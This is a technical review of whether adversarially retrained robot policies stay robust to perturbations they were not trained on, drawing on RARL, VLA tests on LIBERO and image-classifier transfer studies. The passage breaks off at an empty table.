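# Whether adversarially retrained robot policies withstand perturbations they were not trained on

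## What adversarial retraining does, and what counts as an unseen perturbation

A robot policy is the learned function that maps a robot's observations to its actions. Policies often fail when some detail of the task differs from their training. Adversarial retraining is one remedy, in which engineers search for changes that make the policy fail, then train it further on those changes. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, applied it to an arm that pushes a USB plug into a socket. They found a slightly deformed plug that cut the arm's success rate from 90% to 22.5%, trained the policy further on both that plug and the ordinary one, and brought success on the deformed plug back to 90%. Their experiments do not establish whether the retrained policy also works with a different deformed plug, a tilted camera or a shove from the side.

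### The retraining loop

The procedure runs in a loop of four steps.

1. Choose what may go wrong, and by how much. The engineer fixes a perturbation set, Ω, which contains every perturbation the method may use. Part of the definition of Ω is a budget, the maximum size of a perturbation. For the plug, Ω holds the shapes that result from moving a few chosen points on the plug's surface while other points stay put.
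2. Search Ω for failures. A search algorithm proposes perturbations, runs the policy under each and keeps the damaging ones. Goel and colleagues had no gradients to follow, since they treated both the simulator and the policy as black boxes. They kept a population of candidate shapes, shifted a random subset of the movable points in each, ran the policy on every shape from many starting poses, and copied the shapes with the lowest success into the next round.
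3. Train the policy on the failures, mixed with nominal (unperturbed) cases so that it does not lose the original task.
4. Search again, this time against the retrained policy, whose weak spots may lie elsewhere.

Methods differ mostly in how many times they repeat the cycle of searching for perturbations and retraining the policy. The plug experiment used a single round. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced an older method for simulated walking and balancing robots that uses many rounds. Its adversary is a learned policy that applies forces to the robot, for instance to the feet of a two-legged walker. The robot's policy trains for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary trains against a frozen robot policy, and the two keep alternating. Pinto and colleagues explained that a robot trained against an adversary that never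 changes could overfit to that adversary's behavior. More recently, *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) built the search into training by running a short search at every training step.

### The minimax objective

Behind the loop stands one formula, the minimax objective:

max over π of min over ω in Ω of J(π, ω)

π is the policy, ω is a single perturbation from the perturbation set Ω, and J(π, ω) measures how well the policy performs under ω. In reinforcement learning, J is usually the expected sum of rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. In tests of robot arms, it is more often the success rate. For any given policy, the inner minimum is its performance under the most harmful perturbation in Ω. The outer maximum selects the policy with the highest worst-case performance. The formula covers only perturbations in Ω, so solving it does not by itself guarantee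 good performance under others.

Nobody computes the inner minimum exactly for a policy of realistic size. In their survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) note that the problem is NP-hard when the uncertainty concerns the environment's dynamics and rewards and the set has no special structure, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. In practice, a search algorithm returns some perturbation ω′ that stands in for the true worst case. Since ω′ is only one member of Ω, J(π, ω′) is always at least the true minimum. Estimation noise aside, any error in a measured "worst case" therefore makes the policy look more robust than it is.

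The settings used by Guo and colleagues show how rough the stand-in can be. To find damaging action noise, they take three gradient steps of 0.01 each and limit the noise to 0.03 per action component. The steps are chosen to raise the policy's training error, because task success has no gradient. They checked this substitute under action noise and found that higher error went with lower success, with a correlation of −0.95. For perturbed inputs such as images, a selection rule picks the perturbation type that has recently raised the training error most, with a bonus for types it has seldom tried. They acknowledge that more gradient steps would give a stronger search but require more memory and training time.

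Domain randomization, the usual alternative, trains the policy under randomly drawn perturbations instead of searching for the worst ones. This replaces the minimum in the formula with an average over Ω. It takes less computation, but the result depends on how often each perturbation is drawn. Studies can easily mix the two objectives. Guo and colleagues train against approximate worst cases, but they define robustness as an average over Ω and report the mean success rate over 17 kinds of perturbation. That mean can rise even if the policy does no better on the kind it handles worst.

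### Channels, families and the policies under test

Many of the recent experiments concern vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Two that come up repeatedly are OpenVLA, which generates actions as discrete tokens, much as a language model generates words, and π0, which produces short sequences of continuous motion.

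The common test bed is LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks on which researchers score policies by success rate. As *LIBERO* (2023) describes the suites, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate in the Spatial tasks, and only the spatial relations vary. In the Object suite, the robot picks and places a different object in each task. The Goal suite keeps the objects and layout fixed but changes what the robot should do with them, and the Long suite draws on a larger, more varied collection of tasks. LIBERO's original purpose was to study lifelong learning, so robustness researchers add the perturbations themselves.

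Perturbations can enter through four channels: the observation, the instruction, the action, or the physical environment. Perturbations of one kind within a channel form a perturbation family. Guo and colleagues test 17 families across all four channels.

| Channel | Families in the test of Guo and colleagues | One of the test budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Gaussian noise, dead pixels, motion blur, color jitter, image rotation, image shift | Rotation of up to 20° either way |
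| Instruction | Changed vocabulary, changed sentence structure, distracting or garbled prompts | No numerical limit |
| Action | Uniform noise, Gaussian noise, constant bias, random flips, sudden spikes | Bias of 0.03 on every action component |
| Physical environment | External force, irrelevant objects, lighting changes | Push of 200 newtons for about five time steps |

The boundaries between channels are partly a matter of convention. A change in the room's lighting reaches the policy only through the camera, so it acts much like an observation perturbation. A push on the arm makes the robot move wrongly, as action noise does. Two families of perturbation from different channels can be more alike than two from the same channel.

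### Five meanings of "unseen"

Papers describe a perturbation as "unseen", "unforeseen" or "held-out" in at least five situations, which run here from near to far.

The mildest kind of unseen perturbation is a new instance of a family the policy was trained on. If training covered image rotations of up to 20°, for example, a 13° rotation that was never sampled in training would count. So would a second deformed plug found by the same search under the same limits.

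A larger-budget perturbation belongs to the same family as those used in training but exceeds the size allowed there. Guo and colleagues retrained with action noise of up to 0.03 and tested with uniform noise of up to 0.04, which is slightly above the training limit if both figures use the same units. They report that training on small perturbations found by search was enough to protect against larger noise in tests.

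A new search algorithm may search the same set of perturbations, Ω, but find different points in it. For example, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested retraining on OpenVLA policies that failed every time under two methods of attacking the camera image. After retraining on one method, success on the Goal suite rose to 60.4% under that method but only 2.8% under the other. Such comparisons isolate the effect of the algorithm only if both algorithms search the same Ω; otherwise the family of perturbations changes too.

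Image-classification researchers have mostly used "unseen" to mean a new family of perturbations in the same channel. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on small pixel changes and tested them on other perturbations found by search, including fog, snow and warping. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses "unseen attacks" in the same sense and reports results for the trained and unseen attacks side by side.

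The unseen perturbations farthest from training are those that act through a new channel. Guo and colleagues write that their method generalizes to unseen perturbations, and give external force as their example. Their training used noisy actions and altered inputs but no external force.

Zhang and colleagues use "held-out" in yet another way, to refer to the task suite. In their main experiment, they apply the defense to a policy from a task suite that was not used to develop the defense, but the attack is of the same kind the defense was trained on.

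Distance on this scale does not measure difficulty. An adaptive test, which searches for new perturbations against the retrained policy, can be severe even when it produces only new instances of the trained family. On the Long suite, Zhang and colleagues retrained a policy against adversarial patches, which are printed-looking patterns in the camera's view. The retrained policy succeeded 85.2% of the time when they replayed patches made for the old policy, but 43.8% of the time when they optimized new patches against it.

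### Measuring transfer

Transfer is the change in success, relative to the same policy before retraining, under perturbations absent from retraining. It can be recorded in a table with a row for each perturbation used in retraining and a column for each one used in testing. This layout goes back to image classification, where Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran 32 attacks of five types against classifiers trained on each type. Their table gives raw accuracies, so calculating transfer requires subtracting the accuracy of a classifier without adversarial training. Training against strong elastic warping of the image improved accuracy against strong warping but lowered it against every other attack.

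Guo and colleagues tested partial versions of their method, and a few cells of such a table can be calculated by subtracting their results. The first row gives the success rate of π0 without their training, averaged over LIBERO tasks. The other two rows give the change in percentage points.

| Retrained on | Action bias | Dead pixels | Image rotation | External force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (success rate, %) | 23.0 | 20.8 | 73.3 | 37.1 |
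| Searched action noise only | +21.9 | +20.0 | −9.2 | +1.9 |
| Perturbed inputs only | +14.0 | +70.0 | +20.7 | +0.8 |

For the policy retrained on action noise, the action-bias cell measures how well it learned what it was trained on, and the other three cells measure transfer. The retraining helped a good deal against dead pixels but did harm under rotated images. Both are observation perturbations, so an average over that channel would have hidden the difference. The changes in the external-force column are small. Zhang and colleagues ran 500 episodes per condition, so chance alone gives the difference between two success rates near 40% a standard error of about 3 points. Four times as many episodes would halve that error, but +1.9 would still be hard to tell from zero.

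A high score after retraining is weak evidence of robustness without the original policy's score under the same perturbation. The full method of Guo and colleagues reaches 95.5% under motion blur, but π0 without retraining already reached 93.7%, so the blur was nearly harmless.

Testing at a single perturbation budget can mislead in a similar way. In their later paper, Kang and colleagues took a classifier trained on one type of pixel change and attacked it with elastic warping. It seemed well defended under slight warping, and only stronger warping showed that the robustness had not carried over. They therefore test each attack at six sizes and divide the summed accuracy by the best that training directly against that attack achieves. This makes results for weak and strong attacks comparable and gives a sense of how much of the attainable protection a policy has gained without training on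 that attack.

Replayed perturbations also inflate the score, because the search that found them targeted the policy before it was retrained. On the Long suite, the patch-trained policy started at 10.0% and gained 75.2 points under replay but 33.8 in the adaptive test. Both gains are real, but only the adaptive figure comes from a search against the retrained policy, which is the one that would be deployed.

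Most cells of the table for robots are still empty. Goel and colleagues retrained separate policies on two deformed plugs but did not report how well either policy handled the other's plug, which would be the nearest kind of transfer. There are three views on what the missing results would show. The first is that robustness carries over, because a policy that learns to survive failures found by search also learns behavior that helps against other disturbances. The second is that robustness is limited to what was trained, so the policy would be about as fragile against each new perturbation family or search algorithm as it was before retraining. The third is that robustness to new perturbations depends on the breadth of training, so a policy trained on many kinds of perturbation will handle a new one better than a policy trained against the worst case of a few.

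## The case that robustness carries over

A policy receives an observation and returns an action, so a perturbation reaches it only indirectly, through a few kinds of effects. The robot or an object ends up somewhere unexpected, the motion differs from the one the policy chose, or the policy's estimate of the situation is wrong. If a policy has learned to recover from one of these effects, the argument goes, it should recover whatever the cause. For example, a gripper that a passing hand knocks two centimeters to the left needs much the same correction as one that drifts two centimeters because a joint is stiff.

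Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, used a standard model of a robot in which each effect has its own place:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; μ) + ν

o_t = g(s_t) + ω

At time t, the robot and its surroundings are in state s_t, and the robot takes action a_t. The next state is f(s_t, a_t; μ) + ν, where μ stands for physical parameters such as mass and friction, and ν is a displacement of the state. The policy receives only an observation o_t, which may contain an error ω. If the mass changes, μ becomes μ′ and the next state shifts by f(s_t, a_t; μ′) − f(s_t, a_t; μ), which is a displacement like ν. A policy trained under displacements of that size and direction has therefore already trained on the same effect, even if the mass never changed during training.

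For example, a motor that pushes a cart of mass m with force F gives it an acceleration of F/m. If the cart becomes 20% heavier, its acceleration falls to F/(1.2m), the same as if something pushed back on the original cart with a sixth of the motor's force. Because this opposing force would vary with the motor's force, a constant push in training could not imitate it. An adversary that chooses a new force at every moment could, within its budget and under some further formal conditions.

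### Training against pushes, testing on ice

Pinto and colleagues built Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) on an idea from H∞ control, a branch of control theory that treats errors in an engineer's model as disturbances chosen by an opponent. In their example, high friction resembles extra forces at the points of contact that oppose the motion. They wanted a robot that learns to walk on carpet to be able to walk on ice too. Training on every possible difference between the two would require a complete list of them, which they considered infeasible. They relied instead on the hypothesis that a policy robust to all disturbing forces would also be robust to changed conditions.

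In RARL, the robot's policy and the adversary train in alternation, and both observe the state and act at every time step. The robot's policy receives the task reward, and the adversary receives the negative of that reward. The adversary's force is limited. If the limit is zero, the method reduces to ordinary training, and if it is too high, the adversary can prevent the robot from ever learning the task.

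Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies on each of five tasks, from different random starting points. The rewards below are for the best policies when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (balance a pole on a cart) | Center of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (run on two legs) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
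| Swimmer (move through a thick fluid) | Center of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (hop on one leg) | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d (walk on two legs) | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

They then ran an adaptive test, training a new adversary against each frozen policy, and the RARL policies held up better. That test used the same family of perturbations as training, so they changed the physics to test transfer. Each robot had trained with a single mass (3.53 in the simulator's units for both Hopper and Walker2d) and the standard friction. At test time they varied the mass of the pole or the torso, then the friction, then both together for Hopper and HalfCheetah. They left out Swimmer because neither change affects it much. The ordinary policies lost a large part of their reward when friction changed, and the RARL policies lost less. The RARL policies also did better when mass changed, and they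 earned more reward for most combinations of mass and friction.

Pinto and colleagues present these results as graphs, without a table of the gains. On average, the RARL policies were already better than the separately trained ordinary policies when nothing was disturbed. Among the best policies, this advantage was about 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d. Some of the lead under a changed mass may therefore come from RARL producing better walkers in general, rather than from transfer. A control group trained under random pushes would help separate the effect of searching for pushes from the effect of being pushed at all. *Taming the Adversary* (2026), a study of pendulum balancing, includes such a group, with random sideways forces on the same body part that the adversary pushes.

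The adversary learned to push horizontally against Hopper's motion while the robot was in the air. When the foot touched the ground, the adversary applied forces that counteracted gravity and reduced friction, although no one had programmed it to imitate a slippery floor. This is good evidence for the common-effect argument, but it also makes the friction test less of a surprise, because the robot had in effect already trained on slippery ground.

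### Displaced states and corrupted actions

Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies on four of these tasks under either displaced states or changing physical parameters. They followed the gradient of the size of the policy's action to find perturbations that provoke violent movements. As a control, they trained other policies under random perturbations of the same kinds. They do not report results for faulty observations, and they tested each policy only on the kind of noise it had trained on, so their experiments don't show whether practice with changing physics helps a policy with a faulty sensor.

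Mandlekar and colleagues did test policies trained on searched perturbations under random ones, and vice versa. In the pendulum task, the policy trained on searched displacements stayed robust under random ones at every frequency tested, while the randomly trained policy did worse when they were frequent. Under searched displacements, the adversarially trained policy did better within the range of frequencies used in training, but the randomly trained one seemed to hold up better beyond it. Policies trained under either searched or random changes to physical parameters kept most of their reward when mass and friction took new fixed values, and Mandlekar and colleagues concluded that the search had no clear substantial benefit. Because results varied so much between training runs, they selected the best of 15 for each kind of policy.

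They suggested that robustness might spread widely because a controller that uses little effort has strength in reserve against any physical disturbance, whether or not it resembles the ones in training. A controller already working near the limit of its strength can fail after a small change in the physics. For linear systems, they gave a bound along these lines, which follows from an earlier result in control theory. In their experiments, adversarial training reduced the average effort from 1.413 to 0.015 on the pendulum and from 15.2 to 8.7 on Walker. But effort rose from 2.2 to 4.6 on Hopper and slightly on HalfCheetah, so spare strength can explain the robustness in at most two of the four tasks.

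Corrupted actions give a cleaner case, since there the training and test perturbations enter at different points. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two ways for an adversary to interfere. In the first, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability α. In the second, the robot always carries out a blend,

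(1 − α) · (policy's action) + α · (adversary's action).

They compare the first to a sudden shove and the second to a steady opposing force, like the one a heavier body would produce. They trained both versions with α = 0.1 on simulated robots of normal mass, then removed the adversary and tested the policies on robots with masses not used in training. In most tasks, both versions beat a policy trained without an adversary.

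Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on Hopper based on performance under changed mass, so the Hopper result partly reflects tuning for the test. The other tasks, where they kept those settings, provide better evidence. On one of these, the pendulum, the replacement version did worse than ordinary training. The researchers suspected either that the Hopper settings suited the pendulum poorly or that the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn to balance.

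On Hopper, the replacement version prepared policies for a heavier body better than the blended version did, though the order differed elsewhere. The blended version should have done better if robustness carried over only between perturbations with similar effects. Training against sudden shoves may teach something more general than how to resist a steady load, but the blended version may also simply be harder to train, since small changes in its settings produced large changes in performance. Training with an adversary also improved results without any perturbation, which Tessler and colleagues took as a sign that it acts partly as regularization, a general guard against overfitting. That kind of robustness could extend to perturbations whose effects differ from the adversary's.

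Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) also trained against corrupted actions, in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, but made a narrower claim. They attacked the engine commands of a simulated moon lander, which cut an ordinary policy's average reward from 2.21 to 0.74. A policy trained against the attack scored 2.39 under it. They claimed robustness only to "similar perturbations", which fits their evidence, since they did not test the policy under altered physics.

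### Robustness without an adversary

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, supply a mathematical argument. They studied maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a common method that has no adversary. It adds a bonus for varied behavior to the ordinary reward:

J(π) = expected sum over t of [ r(s_t, a_t) + α H(a_t | s_t) ]

H is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in state s_t, which measures how unpredictable that choice is. α sets the size of the bonus and is unrelated to the α of Tessler and colleagues. Maximizing this objective provably protects against two kinds of change.

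One such perturbation is a change in the reward function r. For a given policy, J equals the lowest total reward the policy could receive if an opponent replaced r with another reward function from a limited set. The set excludes functions that lower the reward too much overall, but the opponent can concentrate the reductions on the states and actions the policy favors.

The other is a change in the dynamics, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. The opponent must keep the new probabilities close to those of training. Its total change over an episode is limited to ε, so it can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. Making a previously likely transition improbable counts most toward this limit. Eysenbach and Levine show that ε is at least as large as the total entropy of the policy's actions over the episode, so more varied behavior protects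 against larger changes. In their worked example with one-dimensional motion, the opponent makes the motion noisier and shifts each next state by a constant amount, which produces the kind of displaced state that the common-effect argument starts from.

The dynamics result comes with a complication. To perform well on reward r under altered dynamics, one has to train on a different, more pessimistic reward,

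(1/T) log r(s_t, a_t) + H(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

where T is the length of the episode and the last term is the randomness of the environment itself. The original reward must be positive, and the last term is hard to estimate unless the environment is equally random everywhere, in which case it drops out. Eysenbach and Levine state outright that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. They also leave open whether their protected set covers the sets that other robust methods use.

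Their experiments are still encouraging. On the changed-mass tests of Tessler and colleagues, maximum-entropy training with a large bonus did at least as well as the two adversarial methods. In another test, a simulated arm had to put a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm moved the hole to the worst position within a given distance. Ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimeters, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did. In a third task, pushing a puck to a goal, policies trained with the largest bonus performed best when something knocked the puck aside mid-episode.

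Eysenbach and Levine attribute these results to the variety of the learned behavior. The ordinary policy always took the same route to the hole, whereas the maximum-entropy policy used many, and some of them still worked after the change. This suggests a second source of robustness besides learning to correct a displacement. A policy can learn several ways of doing the task, and a perturbation that blocks one may leave another open. Adversarial retraining may not produce such variety, however, since an adversary might just as well drive a policy toward the single safest route.

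### Pushes, masses and more recent tests

In nearly all of these experiments, the training and test perturbations both act on the robot's motion. A change in mass or friction behaves much like an extra force, and a corrupted action makes the motors apply the wrong force. The results therefore support transfer between perturbations with similar effects, including some that enter through different channels, but provide much less evidence about perturbations whose effects differ.

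Later work has mostly confirmed transfer within this group. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained policies in fixed physics, using a generative model to produce difficult but plausible sequences of events. When tested under changed mass, friction and gravity, the method outperformed both robust and ordinary alternatives in most environments. The same idea has also been applied to real robots, using random perturbations instead of searching for harmful ones. According to *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025), adding random forces to a robot's joints in simulation gives about the same performance on the physical robot as randomizing its physical parameters, with less tuning, suggesting that random forces can substitute for many unknown physical details.

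Later evidence for RARL itself is weaker. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) compared it with other methods under rescaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque, giving each method the same amount of simulated experience and networks of the same size. Outside the range of conditions used in training, ordinary policies collapsed, domain randomization slowed the decline without preventing it, and RARL was unstable. The paper proposes a competing method, which came out ahead, so some caution is due. Still, RARL's instability under rescaled mass and friction weakens the case that robustness carries over, because the forces used in its training are supposed to imitate those changes.

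### What the view predicts for a rotated camera image

After a push, the policy can correct the error because it observes where the robot ended up, but a rotated image corrupts the information it needs for the correction. Xu and colleagues make this difference explicit in their formula for uncertain observations, in which the policy chooses an action based on a false state but the action's effect depends on the true one.

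A small calculation shows why skill at recovering from pushes need not help. Suppose a gripper should settle at position 0 and at each step corrects a fraction k of the error it perceives. If a steady push adds d to its position at every step, then

s_{t+1} = s_t − k·s_t + d,

and the gripper settles at d/k. Training against pushes favors stronger corrections: raising k from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the final error from 5d to 2d. Now take away the push and let the camera report every position with a constant error b. The motion becomes

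s_{t+1} = s_t − k·(s_t + b),

and the gripper settles at −b whatever the value of k. The stronger correction only gets it to the wrong place sooner.

The error caused by rotating the camera varies slightly, and whether training against pushes helps depends largely on how the policy uses the image. If the policy steers by the visible gap between gripper and target, a 20° rotation sends the gripper off at an angle, but the gap still shrinks as it approaches. Practice at correcting a crooked path might then help. A policy trained with a fixed camera may instead have learned to match each place in the image to a place on the table. The rotation would then make it reach for the wrong place, and better recovery from pushes would not help.

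If the common-effect argument is right, retraining on pushes should help against changed mass, friction and faulty motors, and retraining on shifted images should help against rotated ones, because shifts and rotations both displace the policy's estimate of where things are. Robustness should transfer little between the two groups, except where a policy can still see its mistakes and correct them. A bolder version of the argument is that every perturbation eventually leads to a wrong action, so practice with wrong actions should help against all perturbations.

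The walking and balancing experiments cannot distinguish between these versions, because their policies received joint angles and velocities directly and had no camera. The closest evidence comes from *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025), which trains for predictable movement without an adversary. Across six locomotion tasks, its policies outperformed all the alternatives under changed mass and action noise, but the paper claims the same for observation noise only when the noise was small. Guo and colleagues report partial results for π0, a policy that does use a camera. Retraining it on action noise alone reduced its success under rotated images, which counts against the bolder version. The retraining also left success under external force almost unchanged, whereas both versions predict a clear gain.

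## The case that robustness stays with what was trained

In retraining, a policy earns the same reward whether it succeeds through a general skill or through a trick that works only for the perturbations it meets there, and the trick is often easier to learn. Suppose an adversary nudges an object sideways just as a robot arm closes its gripper. The arm could learn to watch the object and follow it, which would also help if someone bumped the table. Or it could learn to open the gripper wider, which is enough for nudges of a centimeter but doesn't help with a rotated camera image and makes the gripper hit other objects nearby. If retraining usually finds the easiest fix, a policy will be robust to the perturbations it trained on and to few others.

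The fullest early evidence for this view comes from image classifiers, networks that assign labels to pictures. By 2019, researchers had tried far more combinations of training and test perturbations on classifiers than the robot studies cover. But classifiers don't act on the world, so these results apply to robots only by analogy.

### A cheap fix in a digit classifier

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found such a fix inside a network that reads handwritten digits. Nearly every pixel in these pictures is black (0) or white (1). They trained the network against an opponent that could change every pixel at once, each by at most 0.3 (an L∞ limit). The network's first layer learned filters that output zero until a pixel passes a threshold, usually 0.3. Brightening a black pixel to 0.3 therefore changes almost nothing that the later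 layers receive.

The threshold is useless against an attacker who changes a few pixels by a lot. L1 and L2 limits both allow this, because L1 caps only the sum of the sizes of the changes and L2 caps only the square root of the sum of their squares. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent against the most damaging of several attacks of each type, chosen separately for each picture.

| Trained against | L∞ attacks | L1 attacks | L2 attacks |
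|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| L∞ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| L1 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 |
| L2 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

In the L∞ row, training gave near-perfect defense against the trained attack and almost no change under the other two, as this view predicts. The L1 and L2 rows partly contradict it, because training against either one gave a large gain under the other, though none under L∞. Here robustness extended beyond the trained perturbation, but only to a similar one.

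The threshold also weakened gradient-based attacks, because a filter whose output is zero gives no gradient to show which black pixels to brighten. The L∞-trained network scored 78.1% under a standard gradient-based L2 attack, which alone would have suggested excellent transfer, but an attack that used no gradients cut this to 14.0%.

### When harder training makes other attacks worse

In their transfer study, Kang and colleagues found that training on strong warping did harm. They also compared two similar training attacks and found that training against L2 changes gave slightly lower accuracy than L∞ training under L∞ attacks, but higher accuracy under all the others.

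They also showed that a test can easily exaggerate the lack of transfer. When they deliberately left out the weaker versions of the warping attack, training against other attacks seemed to give almost no protection from warping. With the weaker versions included, the same classifiers resisted mild warping well. A robot study that tests only severe perturbations could understate transfer in the same way.

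In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang and colleagues expanded the experiment to 48 classifiers and eight types of attack. Six types served as unseen attacks: L1 changes, warping, fog, snow, striped noise, and changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression uses. The table shows results for classifiers trained against L∞ changes of increasing size, measured on the 0–255 scale of pixel brightness. An attack score of 100 equals the best accuracy achieved by training directly against that attack.

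| Largest change in training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures (%) | Score against L∞ | Mean score against six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Mild adversarial training tripled the score against unseen attacks. Beyond a budget of 8, the score against L∞ attacks kept rising for a while, but the score against unseen attacks fell. Kang and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers were fitting the training attack at the expense of others. Lower accuracy on ordinary pictures might explain part of the fall, but it cannot explain all of it, because a classifier trained against strong L2 changes had even lower ordinary accuracy (68.3%) and still scored 50.5 against the unseen attacks.

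On average, transfer was positive at every budget, so retraining did not leave these classifiers as fragile as before against everything new. The weaker claim that, past some point, more training against one perturbation family reduces robustness to others still holds. The best L2-trained classifier improved against every unseen attack except fog, but it averaged only 50.7, while classifiers trained directly on each attack scored above 80, and often above 90.

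Adding a second attack to training did not close the gap. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation and raised the average from 50.7 to 50.9. Training on L∞ and warping together gave scores of at most 65 against warping, compared with 68 to 91 for training on warping alone.

### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

A narrow fix can fail to help against other perturbations. It does harm only if increasing robustness to one perturbation reduces robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh used a simple statistical model from earlier research to prove that this trade-off can affect every possible classifier.

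The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier has to guess it from d + 1 numbers:

x_0 = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x_1, …, x_d = independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d

For example, if p = 0.95, α = 2 and d = 10,000, then η = 0.02. x_0 matches the label 95% of the time, while each of the other numbers is almost pure noise. But the sum of those other numbers has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time. A classifier could do well using either x_0 or this sum.

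An L∞ opponent can change every number by up to 2η, which is 0.04. This is far too little to turn x_0 from 1 into −1, but shifting every weak clue by 0.04 against the label moves their mean from yη to −yη, so together they look exactly like the weak clues of the opposite label. An L1 opponent can make changes whose sizes add up to 2, which is just enough to reverse x_0 but far too little to matter to the sum of the weak clues, which is in the hundreds.

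A classifier that relies on x_0 is therefore right 95% of the time under the L∞ attack and at most 5% of the time under the L1 attack. One that relies on the sum is right about 2% of the time under the L∞ attack and 98% under the L1 attack. Retraining the second classifier on L∞ attacks could make it rely on x_0 instead, and it would then lose its robustness to L1 attacks.

A cleverer classifier cannot escape this. Consider inputs whose strong clue follows the pattern of label +1 and whose weak clues follow the pattern of label −1. They arise when the L∞ opponent attacks a case whose true label is +1, because this opponent leaves the strong clue alone and reverses the weak ones. They also arise when the L1 opponent reverses the strong clue in a case whose true label is −1. The two sets of inputs have the same probability distribution, so nothing in the numbers distinguishes them, yet the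 right answers are opposite. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on these inputs, and b the probability that it answers +1 on their mirror images, where the strong clue follows −1 and the weak ones +1. Then

accuracy under the L∞ attack = ½ (1 + a − b)

accuracy under the L1 attack = ½ (1 + b − a)

A classifier's accuracies against the two attacks always add up to 1, whatever its size or training method. Any gain against one attack therefore brings an equal loss against the other, and the classifier's average accuracy is no better than guessing.

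Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same result for L∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts, a combination that matters more for a robot's camera. In this case, the shift moves the strong clue to an unknown position among the weak ones. A classifier can ignore every position the strong clue might occupy, but it then depends on the weak clues that L∞ changes corrupt. A robot that could trust either of two sensors, but not both, would face a similar choice.

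The conflict depends on the size of the budgets. If the L∞ opponent in the example may change each number by only 0.01, the sum of the weak clues still has the right sign about 84% of the time, and the L1 opponent barely affects that sum. One classifier can then resist both attacks fairly well. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are much more complex than their model.

They found a milder conflict on real photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color pictures. An ordinary classifier scored zero under both L∞ and L1 attacks. L∞ training raised these scores to 71.0% and 16.4%, and L1 training to 53.4% and 66.2%. A classifier trained on whichever attack did more damage to each picture reached 65.7% and 62.5%, each about four or five points below the classifier trained only on that attack. Rotations and shifts fit this view better, since a classifier trained on them still scored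 zero under L∞ attacks.

A classifier trained on two types of perturbation was also less accurate when an attacker could combine them. It had trained on both L∞ changes and rotations with shifts, and it scored 65.7% when the attacker chose one type for each image. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both in the same image.

### Robot controllers that acquire new errors

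In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues asked how adversarial training affects a robot's behavior when nobody is attacking it. They distinguished three patterns of error. A transient error is a bad output for one input when the network handles all the nearby inputs correctly, such as a single misread camera frame. A systematic error affects every input, as when a car always steers slightly left. With a conditional error, the average error is above some threshold inside a region and below it elsewhere, as when a robot fails only near a wall.

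Researchers have studied a broader form of adversarial training in which engineers specify "safety domains", sets of inputs for which certain outputs are acceptable. Training minimizes the network's average error on ordinary data plus a weighted penalty for its worst error in each domain. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case where each domain is a small neighborhood around a training example.

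Lechner and colleagues prove that a network trained this way has at least as high an expected error outside the domains as inside them. Under further assumptions, they argue that the additional errors tend to lie near the domains' edges. The proof is short because it assumes that the error on ordinary data does not fall below the limit enforced inside the domains. It therefore describes where errors occur if a network can't satisfy both demands, but it doesn't establish that a network can't satisfy them.

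The experiment used a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one meter. One network detects the hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. Another converts laser scanner readings into one of seven movement commands. The researchers tested each network in seven scenarios.

| Network | Strictness of training | Accuracy on held-out data (%) | Result in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
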